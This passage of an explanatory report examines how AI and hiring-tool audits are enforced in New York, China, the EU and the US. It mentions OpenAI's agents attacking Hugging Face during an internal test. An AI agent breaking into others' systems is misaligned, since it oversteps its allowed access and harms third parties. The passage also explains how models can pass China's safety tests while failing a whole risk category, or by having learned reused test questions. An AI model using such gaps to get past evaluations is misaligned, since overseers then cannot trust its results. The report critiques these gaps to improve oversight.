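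### New York's re-check of its own reviews

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, for example, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7.

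Under the law, an audit "shall include but not be limited to" this kind of test, so an auditor may look for other problems. In practice, the audits measure only differences by race and gender, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). A tool that rejected nearly everyone over 50 could therefore receive a good report.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforces the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality, data and methods of the audits, the independence of the auditors, and whether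 companies had published the results properly.

If all 17 violations are real and include the one the city found, the city's review had a sensitivity of about 6%. If only half are real, the sensitivity was about 12%. The true figure could be lower in either case, because the Comptroller's staff may have missed violations too. Both teams checked compliance with the law, so neither count estimates how many hiring tools discriminate.

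The city had a formal workbook for such reviews and a technology office it could have consulted, but used neither. Its staff had written instructions and were looking for known violations in public documents, which is far easier than finding an unmodelled hazard. The department has agreed to use technical experts and to ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so the number of real violations may never be known.

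The 32 companies were also a biased sample. The city took them from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed companies with published audits, so the sample could not have included an employer that had ignored the law entirely. There may be many such employers. Researchers who examined 267 employers found audit reports from only 14, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every report they could find by November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

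Some employers with no published audit may have no duty to publish anything. The law applies only if a tool's output replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for instance by counting for more than any other factor, and the employer first judges whether it does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt, has never had an audit or is hiding a bad one. Most of the published audits met the federal government's rule of thumb for bias, while other research suggests that many tools do not. The researchers therefore suspected that employers withhold unfavourable results. A lawyer might advise this because a published audit showing discrimination could help someone sue.

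Complaints could expose some of these employers, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The city says there is no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and has declined to research why it receives so few complaints. It would have little evidence whether or not the problem was widespread, because its hotline misdirects most calls and its review finds only one in 17 violations.

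### What China's fixed samples can detect

China's rules are the most specific about numbers. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and builds on SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document TC260-003.

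The standard applies to the companies that provide these services, and regulators and outside testers may use it as a reference. Its sampling methods are in a reference appendix, but the most important pass mark is in the main text. In a note, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

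To check training data by hand, the assessor picks at least 4,000 items at random from each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. By the detection formula, if one text in 1,000 contains some dangerous material and the assessor always recognises it, a sample of 4,000 has a 98% chance of including at least one example. If the assessor recognises it only 60% of the time, the chance of finding one is still 91%. If one text in 10,000 contains the material, a collection of a billion texts would have 100,000 dangerous ones, but even an assessor who always recognises the material would have only a 33% chance of finding any.

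Finding one dangerous text in the sample would not fail the data, because the 96% pass mark allows 160 bad items in 4,000. The standard also requires automated checks of at least a tenth of the data, with a stricter pass mark of 98%. Both tests measure whether the data is mostly clean and are not designed to keep out a rare but dangerous text. The standard separately requires companies to filter all their training data.

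The test of a model's answers has a similar weakness. The assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, then draws at least 1,000 at random. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the listed risks. A draw of this size measures the overall failure rate well. A model that would fail 8% of a 2,000-question bank will almost always pass the test, and one that would fail 12% will almost always fail it.

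But a model can pass even if it gives a harmful answer to every question about one listed risk, such as age discrimination, as long as it answers everything else safely. If the question bank has only the required 50 questions on that risk, about 25 of them will be in the draw. The assessor will almost certainly have evidence of the problem, but the model will still pass because the test allows 100 bad answers.

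A second test checks whether the model refuses questions it should not answer, but it may also miss the fault. The assessor draws 300 questions from a bank of at least 500, and the model must refuse 95% of them. If the bank has 500 questions, and the model answers all 20 that concern age discrimination but refuses the rest, it will pass about 95% of the time. At Brumadinho, too, the auditors had the evidence, but the dam met the pass mark. Setting a separate pass mark for each risk would solve this without adding questions.

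The standard's list has some advantages over one a company writes itself. The company must test for every listed risk, including any it would not have thought of, and the list has open categories such as "other types of discriminatory content". The assessor must also update the question bank at least once a month. But the listed risks mostly concern the content of a model's output. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers might still do well on all these questions if its messages were polite and accurate.

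A company that assesses itself also writes its own test questions. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then test them again. If the final assessment reuses those questions, a model may pass only because it has learned the answers.

### Rules for the developers of advanced AI

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, because it can search the web in response to users' requests. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with this designation. Under the Commission's audit rules, the first audit period starts at about that time, and the auditor must finish the report within a year.

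This will require a yearly audit of ChatGPT, including whether OpenAI has properly identified the systemic risks. These risks include harm to users' mental health, interference in elections and threats to public security. The rules already mention chat functions built on large language models, and require auditors to examine the company's safeguards first and then choose tests based on what they find.

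However, the audit covers only the designated service. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test unrelated to ChatGPT's role as a search engine. An auditor could examine ChatGPT thoroughly and never see the records of such a test. The Commission has begun evaluating the DSA and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The evaluation will therefore probably end before the first audit of ChatGPT is public.

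In the United States, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. At that time, according to NPR, no law required outside evaluations or specified how extensive they should be, and the EU's AI Act only recommended them to large developers.

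Without such a law, the company decides how long the evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, before release. It got four and reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed all this, so readers can at least judge how thorough the evaluation could have been.

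Short deadlines are particularly bad for the search for unmodelled hazards. Suppose an evaluator needs three days to run the tests it has already prepared. With 20 days, it has 17 left to follow up odd results and try new ideas, but with four days it has only one. Cutting the evaluation from 20 days to four removes 80% of the total time and 94% of the time for exploring. A legal minimum evaluation period would therefore help most with exploration, which evaluators are likely to drop first.

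Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that changing this would take a legal mandate. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted laws under which "independent verification organizations" would check AI companies' work, but its chief executive says there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. If a law suddenly required audits of many developers, large accountancy and consulting firms would probably take much of the work, as they did under the DSA. They have the staff, but many also have AI companies as clients or business partners, so the law would need strict rules on who may audit whom.
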